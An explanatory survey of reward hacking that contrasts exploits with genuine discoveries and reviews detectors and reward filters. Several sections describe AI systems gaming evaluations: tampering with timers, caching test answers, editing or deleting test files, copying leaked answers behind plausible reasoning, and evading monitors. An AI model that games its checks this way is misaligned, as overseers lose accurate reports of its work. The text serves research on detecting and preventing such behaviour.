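Surprising results from AI systems are often easier to check than odd readings in astronomy or physics, because people can replay a game, read a program's code or rerun a simulation under new conditions. The cases below are behaviours and outputs that people examined after a system produced them, so they can show what separates an exploit from a discovery. None is a rollout that a reward filter removed, so they can't show how many discoveries such filters lose.

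### A boat race and a game of Go

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, and the researchers had assumed that the points would reflect how well the agent raced. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average it scored 20% more than human players. Completing the course normally could not earn as many points.

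A score 20% above the human average isn't implausible, so a filter that flagged only extreme scores could easily have missed this exploit. Anyone watching the boat would have noticed it quickly. Google DeepMind traces the problem to the points for targets, which are a shaping reward, given for steps toward a goal. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are potential-based, meaning each reward equals the change in some measure of the situation, such as distance along the course. A circling boat would then gain no points overall, because moving back along the course would cancel the points it earned by moving forward.

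AlphaGo's Move 37, from the same year, also looked like a mistake. According to DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that AlphaGo got such probabilities from a policy network that had learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions. A low probability therefore means that people rarely play such a move, not that the move is bad.

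AlphaGo also didn't choose moves by that probability alone. It explored possible continuations of the game, and at each step it examined the move with the highest total of two numbers. One was the average result of the continuations it had already tried from that move. The other was a bonus proportional to

P/(1 + N)

where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move with a P of 40% that the search has tried 3,999 times gets the same bonus as an untried move with a P of 1 in 10,000. An unusual move therefore has to wait longer, but once the search reaches it, good results count as much for it as for any other move. AlphaGo finally plays the move that it has tried most often.

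The result could be trusted because the reward matched the goal. In training, AlphaGo got +1 for winning a game, −1 for losing and nothing for anything else, so it had no equivalent of the boat's targets to collect. However, a win doesn't prove that every move was good, since a strong player can win despite a weak move. DeepMind gives Lee Sedol's Move 78, which helped him win the fourth game, the same 1 in 10,000 odds.

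Even when a game has exact rules for winning, a program can win through a fault in the software around the game. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 student competition at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One program won many games by playing a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include that move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. Like Move 37, this was a winning move that few people would consider, but it won only because of a fault in the other programs and would have been useless against a person.

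### Solutions that evolved in simulations

Lehman and colleagues collected stories like this from researchers in digital evolution. This method repeatedly makes altered copies of programs or designs and, in engineering work, keeps the ones that score best. Like reinforcement learning, it finds whatever the score rewards. Lehman and colleagues chose the stories from 90 submissions for how interesting they were, so the collection can't show how often surprising results are exploits.

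In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary program, so he suspected the simulator. When the braking force became too large for the computer to store, the number rolled over to zero, so a force that would have wrecked the aircraft earned a perfect score.

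Babak Hodjat had a similar surprise while testing a computing platform on the multiplexer problem, in which a program has to pass on one selected input signal. The evolved solution seemed to have too few rules to do this. The experimenters suspected that it was exploiting a bug in the scoring, so they tested it on every possible case, and it passed them all. The program needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the system evaluated them. Testing every case is practical because a multiplexer with 11 binary inputs, for example, has only 2,048. Without this test, the experimenters might have rejected a correct solution for being too short.

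In two other cases, researchers learned how a surprising result was achieved by watching what had evolved. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some scored nearly ten times better than before. These were tall poles with heavy heads, which kicked up their feet and toppled over without jumping. Antoine Cully's team evolved ways of walking for a six-legged robot, so that it could keep moving if its legs were damaged. They searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground, and thought it impossible to walk with no foot touching at all. The search found a way to do it, and a video showed the simulated robot on its back, walking on its elbows.

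Both results met the scoring rule in a way nobody expected. The creatures did so without jumping. The robot did walk, though, and a gait that uses no feet could help a robot whose feet are broken.

The difference between an exploit and a discovery is less clear when a solution relies on a regularity in the test. Laura Grabowski's team evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the team expected even the best ones to go one step too far and lose a little of their score. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps and stopping after a fixed number. In another experiment, researchers wanted neural networks to learn which objects were poisonous. The networks ignored the objects and alternated between eating and not eating, which worked because food and poison always came in turn.

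Lehman and colleagues count the step-counter as a valid solution and the alternation as an exploit. That is reasonable given each team's goals, since alternating avoids the learning that the second experiment was meant to study. But a fixed step count would also fail on a longer trail. Varying the test shows how reliable such a solution is, and randomizing the order of the objects was enough to stop the alternation.

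One experiment included something close to a reward filter. Charles Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms cope with high mutation rates, without letting them evolve to replicate faster. His system tested each new mutant in isolation and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. The test's inputs never changed, and the organisms had evolved to recognise them and stop replicating during the test.

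Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could then replicate faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates down each family line in the normal environment. A reward filter that tests each rollout only once could fail in the same way.

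### GPU programs that seemed too fast

More recent examples come from language models that write kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics processors (GPUs). Developers usually score a kernel by how much faster it runs than a standard version in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI released a system that wrote and improved kernels automatically. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported that the system matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times on those tasks and speedups of 50 times or more on some operations.

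Some of the results were false. Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* that a Twitter user examined several of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory fault in the evaluation code, which sometimes let it avoid the correctness check. Sakana apologised for the oversight in a statement reproduced in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company said that the system had also found other exploits, and that the evaluation had been made harder to trick. Sakana had published its code, so an outsider could find a fault that the company's own tests had missed.

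A follow-up by Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, tested a newer system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, a widely used set of kernel-writing problems. The average speedup was 3.13 times, but it fell to 1.49 times without tasks that had weaknesses such as a wasteful baseline or an output that hardly varied.

They give the code of two kernels that they describe as cheating, but the two are quite different. One multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary matrix and runs 51 times faster than the PyTorch version. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere off its main diagonal, so each entry of the answer needs only one multiplication. The PyTorch version also multiplies all the zeros, so it does 4,096 times as many multiplications for a matrix with 4,096 rows.

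The other kernel runs 124 times faster on a task that combines several operations. One of these, softmax, turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1. In this task each list contains only one number, so its share is always 1. The final answer is therefore the same for every input, and the kernel uses that constant.

Both shortcuts give the right answer to the task as written, but only the diagonal-matrix method is useful for other problems, wherever such a matrix appears. The constant works only because the task was badly designed. Lange and colleagues excluded nearly 90 of the 200 tasks, most of them only because a language model had judged the baseline inefficient. The lower average may therefore leave out some sound improvements along with the exploits.

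Similar exploits appear when models are trained to write kernels. *Kevin* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on 180 KernelBench tasks. The model could trick the evaluation by copying the reference code instead of writing a kernel, so its developers added strict rules against this.

### Comparing a speedup with the limits of the hardware

A GPU can perform only so many calculations and move only so much data per second, and no legitimate program can exceed those limits. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to the benchmark, recommends comparing each kernel's running time with them. It also advises developers to inspect high-scoring outputs carefully, even those that pass every automatic check.

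Its example is multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on Nvidia's H100 GPU, which takes 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. At the chip's peak rate of about 990 trillion operations per second, the calculation needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data needs at least 0.029 milliseconds. The two can overlap, so the longer time is the limit. If a kernel seems to finish sooner, something is wrong. Even a kernel that just reaches the limit should be checked, because the estimate leaves out delays that real programs can't avoid.

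Beating a hardware limit is a better reason to reject a result than rarity. Discoveries are rare too, so a threshold based on past speedups requires a guess about how often real improvements are that large. No legitimate program can beat a correctly calculated hardware limit, so rejecting a result that does requires no such guess. However, this check can't catch an exploit that fakes a modest speedup within the limit.

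Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, built a benchmark of 235 GPU tasks around such limits at Nvidia. Their software estimates the shortest possible running time for each task, and a kernel's score is

S = (B − L) / ((K − L) + (B − L))

where K is the kernel's running time, L is the limit and B is the time of an already optimised baseline. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a kernel that takes 100 scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67 and one that takes 50 scores 1. By this formula a kernel that took 25 would score 2, which is off the scale.

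When a kernel appears to beat its limit, Lin and colleagues treat the result as an "audit signal" rather than rejecting it automatically. They review the calculation of the limit and inspect the kernel for reward hacking.

The limit needs review because their software considers the size of the matrices but not the numbers in them, so it misses savings from zeros, constants or repeated data. Based on size alone, the limit for the diagonal matrix would be 0.138 milliseconds, the same as for any other matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. But a kernel that skips the zeros mainly has to read one full matrix and write another, about 67 million bytes in all, which takes at least 0.020 milliseconds. A legitimate kernel could therefore run several times faster than the calculated limit.

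Even occasional mistakes in the limits make automatic rejection risky. Suppose that 5% of kernels are exploits and that a fifth of those exploits beat their limits. If 1% of legitimate kernels also beat their limits because the limits are wrong, only about 51% of the kernels that beat their limits are exploits. If that 1% falls to 0.1%, the figure rises to about 91%. A team should know how reliable its limits are before using them to reject results automatically.

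Lin and colleagues also check for exploits unrelated to the limit. They rejected 589 submissions (14.5%) using automatic tests and a language model that reads the code. The most common problem, found in 259 kernels, was using less precise numbers than the task required. Another 134 tampered with functions such as the timer, and 67 saved the answer during the correctness test and reused it during the timed runs. A person also reviews any kernel before it becomes a new baseline.

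Lin and colleagues banned kernels from using multiple streams, knowing that this would exclude some legitimate kernels. Streams are queues of tasks that a GPU can work through at the same time, and some exploits hid work in streams that the timer didn't measure. Lin and colleagues considered the ban acceptable because the large calculations in language models usually gain little from multiple streams.

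### Mathematical constructions that could be proved

In mathematics, a surprising result can sometimes be checked completely. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses a language model to rewrite programs and an evaluator to score what they produce, then builds on the programs that score best. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested it on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

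They also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in the scoring instead of solving the problem. Such a gap can arise when a condition has to hold everywhere but the evaluator tests it only at certain points. For example, suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, and the evaluator checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function cos(20πx) equals 1 at every point tested but falls to −1 halfway between them. Testing more points would expose this function, but another could still dip below zero between the new points, so only a proof can show that a function is positive everywhere.

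*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) describes how mathematicians divide the work with AlphaEvolve. The system searches for objects that a program can check, such as arrangements of circles, but it doesn't prove theorems. Mathematicians have to make sure the score measures what they want, and then prove that any pattern they find holds in general.

Georgiev and colleagues used AI systems to prove one of AlphaEvolve's results and put the proof in a form a computer can check. The result concerned the finite field Kakeya problem, which is to determine how small a set of points can be if it contains a complete line in every direction, in a space with a finite number of points. AlphaEvolve found a general way to construct such sets. Deep Think then proved that the construction works and derived a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated the proof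 into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The final result doesn't depend on AlphaEvolve's score, so a flaw in the scoring could not have made it look correct.

Many of the results surprised specialists less than this process may suggest. Javier Gómez-Serrano told Quanta Magazine (*The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026) that an expert might have found any one of them in a few months, but that the group got comparable results in a day or two, often outside its own fields. His co-author Terence Tao cautioned that AI successes in mathematics are scattered among "a big sea of unreported failures".

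### When the answer key may be wrong

Answer keys contain errors too, so a correct but unexpected answer can look like a mistake. The better the model, the more likely it is that the key is wrong when the two disagree. Suppose that 95% of the answers in a key are right and that a model is right on 98% of the problems, with independent errors. When they disagree, the model is right about 71% of the time. If the model is right on only 60% of the problems, this falls to about 7%. A team that routinely trusts the key will therefore be wrong about a larger share of disagreements as its model improves.

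## Experiments on telling exploits from legitimate successes

Researchers test a detector on rollouts they have already labelled as exploits or legitimate successes. Those labels can be wrong, just as an answer key can be wrong about a policy's solution, so the labelling rule affects the detector's measured error rates.

### How researchers decide what counts as an exploit

A program that passes a weak set of tests may have solved the task or exploited a flaw in the tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) counts such a program as a confirmed hack only if it contains one of three known exploits and also fails a stricter set of tests. Neither sign is enough alone, because the exploit may be in code that never runs, the program may be correct without it, or the program may fail the stricter tests for an unrelated reason. *Can escalation channels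 redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts any change to the test files as reward hacking, even if the solution is correct. A detector that flags a correct program that also edited its tests is therefore wrong only under the first definition.

Some researchers avoid this ambiguity by creating the exploits themselves. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) hid answer files and planted bugs in text-based games, and their software records every time a model uses one. The record shows exactly what the model did but not why, and they point out that a model might open a file out of curiosity. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) had a language model write conversations in which a coding assistant cheats in a specified way. The labels for such conversations are more certain, but the conversations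 include only kinds of cheating that somebody has already named.

### Detectors that flag unusual behaviour

In 2022 Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt proposed using anomaly detection to find aberrant policies. Newer methods apply the idea to individual responses. Some use the list of numbers that a reward model computes from each response before scoring it. *InfoRM* (2024) trains the reward model to keep only information that helps predict people's preferences, and looks for responses whose numbers are far from the rest.

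Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a statistical test for exploits. They measure how far each response is from the average of those the model gave before reinforcement learning. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which is measured in standard deviations and allows for correlations between the numbers representing each response. The test flags a response if fewer than 1% of the earlier responses would be that far from the average, assuming they followed a bell curve. With only two numbers per response, the cutoff would be about 3.03 standard deviations. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the responses GPT-4 labelled as exploits were consistently outliers, while the trained model's normal responses stayed close to the earlier ones.

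The expected false-alarm rate is 1% only for responses like the earlier ones. A good response of a new kind could be much more likely to exceed the cutoff. The method partly protects against this because a response with unusual wording or an unusual argument can still look normal in the features that predict preferences. But this depends on the reward model. *InfoRM* found that outliers inside a standard reward model were not reliably exploits.

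Legitimate learning also moves a policy away from its old behaviour. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained policies with and without access to an exploit. Reasoning length and KL divergence from the initial policy changed similarly in both cases, so neither could be used to tell which policy was cheating.

Mechanistic anomaly detection tests whether the policy earned its reward for the usual reason. A detector learns what the policy's internal activity looks like on trusted examples and flags activity that differs. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested this on two models they had trained to answer in two ways. When a question contained a name from one group, such as Alice, the model answered correctly. When it contained a name from a second group, such as Bob, the model used a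 faulty rule that sometimes still gave the right answer. The detectors learned from easy questions with names from Alice's group, then had to distinguish the two groups on harder questions with new names.

The measure of success was the chance that a detector gives a random Bob question a higher anomaly score than a random Alice question. Guessing would give 0.5. One detector averaged 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.94 on Mistral 7B. When both rules gave the same answer, it still scored 0.81 and 0.93, so it could often recognise a right answer that the model had reached in the wrong way. The detector would be less useful in practice than these averages suggest. If the scores formed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 5% of legitimate answers would catch about 31% of the faulty ones on Llama and 69% on Mistral.

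Results also varied greatly between tasks, and no detector worked across all the models and tasks. On Llama, every average for tasks other than arithmetic was below 0.8, and many were close to chance. Detection usually became harder when Johnston and colleagues added more names to an earlier version of the test that had used only Alice and Bob, which suggests that some detectors had been responding to the name. The detectors tended to do well and badly on the same tasks, so combining them may add little.

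This experiment includes some unfamiliar legitimate work, because the trusted questions came from the easiest quarter of each dataset and the test questions from the hardest. But the harder Alice questions only required the model to answer correctly, as usual. A discovery earns its reward for an unusual reason, so even a perfect anomaly detector would flag it. Johnston and colleagues suggest that a team could either discard or investigate a flagged episode. Investigating is better if discoveries matter, because the detector is not designed to separate good anomalies from bad ones.

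### Held-out tests, file edits and judging models

Other detectors look for cheating itself. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three of them on 154 hard programming-contest problems. The solutions came from OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, which each worked in a folder containing tests they could read and edit. A person reviewed the solutions that any detector flagged. The team only spot-checked the rest, so the detectors may have missed more exploits than the results show.

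Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. Codex stored answers to the tests on four of these nine, but on only one of the other 145. Faulty tests therefore make exploits more common as well as failing legitimate programs.

The first detector flagged any program that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out test, which the agents couldn't see. On the 145 sound problems, it caught five of the eight programs that had passed the visible tests with stored answers or with a heuristic that didn't solve the general problem. The other three were heuristics that also passed the held-out tests. The detector also flagged four legitimate attempts out of about 262 that had passed the visible tests, or 1.5%. Across all 154 problems, it flagged 14 programs, so those four made up 29% of the flags.

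Three of the four used an inefficient algorithm, and the fourth missed an unusual case. All four were honest attempts with real faults, so a team might reasonably withhold the reward without treating them as cheating. Each failed only one held-out test. Requiring two failures would have cleared them all, though it might also have let some exploits through.

The second detector flagged any change to the test files. On the sound problems, only Gemini triggered it. Gemini deleted the test script five times after passing the tests, probably because it had learned in training to clean up its own files, and once edited the script, which removed the time limit. All six programs were correct. Gabor and colleagues counted the edit as reward hacking and the deletions as other bad behaviour. A team that wants to reinforce correct programs would consider all six flags false alarms about the solutions,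 but it might still want to discourage the deletions.

The third detector was a language model that read the problem and the final program. GPT-5 judged 308 programs from Codex and Claude Code. It missed two of 12 exploits and wrongly flagged three legitimate programs, or about 1%. With so few exploits, the true share missed could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test, which GPT-5 wasn't shown. Two of the wrongly flagged programs calculated the right answer and then matched the number of decimal places the tests required. The third contained an adjustable parameter.

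Contest programs are short and have a clear purpose, which makes them easier to judge than most software. Gabor and colleagues compare their results with those of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found the same share of missed exploits on more complex tasks, but a false-alarm rate of 4.6%.

### How early the policy knows the answer

Stored answers are visible in a program, but some exploits leave almost no visible evidence. In one experiment in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, the correct answer to each mathematics problem appeared in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. The policy learned to copy it while writing reasoning that seemed to lead to it. To detect this, Wang, Joshi and colleagues cut the reasoning off at several points, made the policy answer immediately and recorded the average reward. A policy that copies the answer can earn the reward long before its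 reasoning reaches a conclusion.

For example, suppose the cuts come after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the reasoning. A policy that copies might be right 90% of the time at every cut, for an average score of 0.9. One that works out the answer might be right 0%, 0%, 10%, 40% and 100% of the time, for an average score of 0.3. The detector flags a response if its score is above the policy's average before training.

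To label the responses, the researchers replaced the correct hint with a wrong one and counted the original success as an exploit if the policy then failed. This is a sensible test of whether the policy depends on the hint, but it can mislabel legitimate successes. Suppose a policy ignores the hint and solves a problem 60% of the time. If it gets one new attempt after each success, the test will label about 40% of its legitimate successes as exploits.

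The effort test did much better than a language model that read the reasoning. For one three-billion-parameter policy, the test's F1 score was nearly 1.0 in mathematics and about 0.6 in coding, compared with about 0.7 and less than 0.1 for the language model. The language model's poor result in coding is consistent with the good results in *EvilGenie*, because a copied solution can be a normal program.

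F1 combines the share of exploits caught with the share of flags that are correct, and it can be high even when the false-alarm rate is also high. With 100 exploits and 100 legitimate successes, a detector that catches 67 exploits and flags no legitimate successes has an F1 of 0.8, the same as one that catches all 100 exploits but also flags 50 legitimate successes. A team that wanted to keep discoveries would strongly prefer the first detector.

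The effort test could also penalise a policy that spots a neat solution at once and spends the rest of its reasoning checking it, because its early answers will be right and the response will look like cheating. Wang, Joshi and colleagues recognise that a policy may similarly solve an easy problem before it writes anything, and that one that has learned to overthink will score higher on everything. They suggest recalibrating the threshold on questions without exploits. That would correct a general rise in scores, but it wouldn't stop the test from flagging a legitimate shortcut that works on only a few problems.

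### Gradient fingerprints

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, tried to find hidden exploits by calculating how training would change the model to make each response more likely. Their method, GRIFT, calculates this change for small components added to five of the model's layers and compresses the result into a "fingerprint" of 1,024 numbers. It then sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. A language model standing in for a human expert inspects the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the exploits.

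Researchers tested GRIFT on mathematics and coding tasks with leaked answers, and on multiple-choice logic puzzles, where an exploit meant choosing the right answer without sound reasoning. In coding and logic, GRIFT's F1 was about 0.8, compared with about 0.6 for the effort test. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.4 in logic and 0.1 in coding. But exploits came to dominate these training runs, reaching 81% in coding by step 300. On a set with that many exploits, a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.90 for exploits.

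At step 5 of the mathematics run, 36% of the responses in the cluster GRIFT flagged were legitimate by the changed-hint test, compared with 80% in the other cluster. If the clusters were the same size, GRIFT would have caught about 76% of the exploits and wrongly flagged about 31% of the legitimate responses. At step 300 of the coding run, 9% of the responses in the flagged cluster and 56% in the other were legitimate, so with equal clusters GRIFT would have caught 67% of the exploits and wrongly flagged 14% of the legitimate responses.

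Inspecting the central responses led to an overestimate of how many responses were legitimate. At step 150 of the coding run, the stand-in expert judged all the inspected responses from the better cluster to be legitimate, but only 55% of the whole cluster passed the changed-hint test. The central responses are the most typical of their cluster, so inspecting them reveals little about those near its edge. A random sample would give a fairer estimate.

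Two clusters may also be too few. In the logic experiment, the fingerprints formed roughly two groups at step 10 and three by step 25, and accuracy fell because GRIFT still divided them into two. A discovery could form its own small group, which GRIFT would have to combine with either the exploits or ordinary work.

### Detecting exploits of a judging model

No program can check the answers to some tasks, such as giving health advice, so a language model scores each response against a written list of criteria called a rubric. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to the score for an irrelevant feature, such as praise for the response itself. They then tested whether detectors with access to the responses and scores, but not the bonus, could find the training step at which the policy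 began to exploit it. They labeled the correct step using the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and how often the feature appeared in high-scoring responses.

Two versions of a monitor that read samples from fixed steps raised no alarm in three of the six runs. An agent that could choose which steps to compare found the exploit in all six, with an average error of 20 steps. General coding agents also found it every time, but some raised the alarm far too early. One flagged longer answers 302 steps early, and another flagged formatting 180 steps early. Longer or better formatted answers may be real improvements, so acting on those alarms could have led a team to reject legitimate progress.

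Rejecting every response with a suspicious feature is also risky. In one run, the exploited feature was a polite or reassuring closing. Before the exploit began, such closings were about as common in successful responses as in unsuccessful ones, so a filter against them would have removed plenty of good advice.

All six runs contained an exploit, so the results don't provide a false-alarm rate for clean training. The experiment also produced two runs in which the policy never exploited the bonus, which would be useful for measuring that rate.

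### False alarms on unfamiliar work

A detector that raises no false alarms on plain examples can still raise many on slightly unusual ones. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to read records of a simple board game and choose guards, software that blocks certain kinds of move. When the records contained a real violation, the models chose the right guard in all 60 runs. When every move was legal and the records had no noticeable pattern, they chose that guard in none of 60 runs. But when some games happened to repeat a square, which was also legal, they chose it in 15 of 60 runs and cited a violation that had not occurred.

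One model made 11 of those 15 errors, so the rate may be very different for other models. The false alarms disappeared when the instructions no longer assumed that something had gone wrong, when one added sentence said that the list of rules was complete, or when the pattern didn't resemble a rule from a familiar game. The models were choosing software for an agent, not filtering rollouts, so this is indirect evidence about reward filters. Still, it suggests that a team should check whether its judging model flags more legitimate work when the prompt tells it to look for cheating.

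Requiring evidence also helped. In a version with four rounds, the unnecessary guard got into 11 of 60 runs when the system accepted any harmless guard. It got into none when a model had to cite a violation that a program could confirm, and the models still added the guards that were needed. A reward filter could require the judging model to identify the line that exploits the tests, and then run the program without that line.

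The false-alarm rates for exploit detectors were measured mostly on ordinary work. The legitimate examples in *EvilGenie* are attempts at contest problems, and those in the leaked-answer experiments are successes on standard mathematics and coding tasks. None of these experiments uses solutions chosen for being valid but unconventional. This is a large gap in the evidence, because a detector with a low overall false-alarm rate, such as GPT-5's 1%, could have a much higher rate on unfamiliar work.

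For a direct test, researchers would collect independently verified solutions that few programmers would write, such as the GPU kernel that skips the zeros in a diagonal matrix. They would mix these with ordinary solutions and exploits, and report the false-alarm rate for the unconventional ones separately. If a detector flagged none of 60 such solutions, its false-alarm rate on similar work would probably be below 5%, so the collection wouldn't have to be huge. The solutions should be recent or obscure, because a judging model may have been trained on descriptions of famous ones.

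## Experiments on training with a filter in place

A detector's error rates on a fixed set of rollouts are a poor guide to how well a reward filter will work in training, because training changes the policy that the detector judges. Wong and colleagues have studied this in the most detail. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open language model with four billion parameters, and repeated each condition ten times with the tasks in a different order. The experiments took 670 training runs.

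Most runs used the coding tasks in which a program can replace the real tests with its own run_tests() function. Wong and colleagues counted a run as a failure if exploits came to outnumber correct programs or the share of correct programs fell below half its starting level. Without a filter, exploits came to outnumber correct programs in all ten runs on the standard tasks.

When a probe or a judging model raised a flag, the first filter imposed a penalty equal to the reward for passing the tests. Most runs still ended in exploits. Policies trained with the judging model solved slightly more problems than the untrained model, and those trained with the probe solved slightly fewer. Both did much worse than policies trained on the same tasks without the loophole.

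### Strong and weak filters

Wong and colleagues then compared screening against two kinds of penalty. A graded penalty grows with the detector's score, and a threshold penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward of every flagged rollout. They also varied the size of the penalties and how readily the detector flagged rollouts.

Weak filters did little to prevent exploits. Fewer runs ended in exploits when the penalties were larger relative to the other rewards early in training (a correlation of −0.65). Penalties worth half the reward for passing did not reduce exploits at all, since a flagged exploit can still score higher than a failed program. Penalties from detectors that rarely raised a flag did not reduce them either.

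Very strong filters caused a different problem, in which the model collapsed into giving only wrong answers. This happened in 40% of runs with a graded penalty at double weight. At that weight, a correct program earns 3.5 but loses 3.0 if the detector gives it a score of 0.5 out of 1. That leaves 0.5, no more than a program gets for compiling without attempting the problem. In one collapsed run that Wong and colleagues examined, nearly all the flagged responses were false alarms, so enough false rejections can ruin a whole run.

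A policy trained against a detector can learn to evade it, and this happened more when the detector had more influence on the reward. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend screening instead of penalties when the detector is a probe. Screening had no such advantage with judging models.

The same team's preliminary benchmark, from December 2025, compared the two responses more directly, but with only three runs per condition. After training, exploits exceeded 20% of responses in four of the screening runs and one of the penalty runs. When the detectors were equally accurate, however, policies trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more of the problems than policies trained with penalties. This is expected if wrongly penalising a legitimate solution does more harm than wrongly screening it out.

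### Screening with perfect labels

Exploits still took hold in four of ten coding runs when Wong and colleagues used perfect labels to screen out every exploit. The labels counted a program as an exploit only if it replaced the tests, passed its own version and failed the real ones. Programs that replaced the tests but failed even their own version stayed in the training data, as did those that replaced the tests and also solved the problem.

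The correct programs that also replaced the tests probably did more harm than the unsuccessful attempts. An unsuccessful attempt scores 0.5 for compiling, the same as an ordinary failure, so training does little to reinforce it. A correct program that replaces the tests scores the full 3.5, and if it is the only success, the update strongly reinforces everything in it, including the replacement function. Keeping these programs avoided rejecting correct solutions, but it also helped to spread the behaviour behind the exploit. Screening could not counteract this, because it drops exploits without penalising them.

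In the preliminary benchmark, screening with perfect labels had looked successful, with exploits in only 0.9% of responses after training. But that benchmark had only three runs, each half as long. If 40% of runs fail, all three will succeed about 22% of the time, so a small experiment can easily miss the problem.

Removing every exploit from the training data can also leave behind the reasoning that leads to exploits. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* describes an experiment with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini a prompt that encouraged exploits, removed the responses that used one, and trained models on the rest without that prompt. GPT-4o then exploited the tests more often than before training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started with high rates, exploited them less often than before, but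 still more often than if the prompt had been kept during training. Azarbal, one of the researchers, notes that the effect can appear even when the training and test tasks come from the same distribution.

With only 146 training examples, the researchers could check many by hand, and they removed two or three exploits that the judging model had missed. Half of the remaining examples mentioned a test case in their reasoning, and 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests. Training probably reinforced that kind of reasoning along with the honest answers. Fine-tuning on the answers alone would test this explanation.

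### Random errors and easier tasks

To test how much accuracy matters, Wong and colleagues made artificial detectors by flipping a random 10% or 30% of the perfect labels. These detectors limited exploits and improved performance as well as or better than real detectors that were at least as accurate before training. This is consistent with random errors doing less harm than systematic ones.

Random errors are also less likely to suppress a new strategy. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of legitimate rollouts at random will let a legitimate new strategy through nine times in ten, however strange it looks, while a real detector with the same error rate could flag that strategy every time.

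Whether exploits earn more reward than honest attempts also depends on how often the policy can solve the tasks. With the 90% detector and a penalty of 3.0, an exploit earns an average of 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.8. Wong and colleagues estimate that an honest attempt earns about 1.25 for a policy that solves 35% of the problems, allowing for some false alarms. By the same arithmetic, an exploit would earn more than an honest attempt if the policy solved fewer than 20% of them.

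Easier tasks reduced exploits, even without a filter. Wong and colleagues report starting performance of 20% on their standard coding tasks and 49% on an easier set of the same size. Exploits took over in 100% of unmonitored runs on the standard tasks and 60% on the easier ones. With ten runs on each set, a gap that large would arise about 9% of the time if difficulty made no difference. Exploits also took over about 70 steps later on the easier tasks, which is stronger evidence because a delay that long is very unlikely to be chance. Doubling the length of the easier runs barely changed the results, so the easier tasks did more than delay exploits.

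The way GRPO computes advantages may explain this. In a group of 16, an exploit's advantage is about half as large when the group also contains eight honest successes as when it contains three. But replacing hard tasks with easy ones also removes the problems the policy can't yet solve, where a discovery would be most valuable.

### Catching more exploits at the price of false alarms

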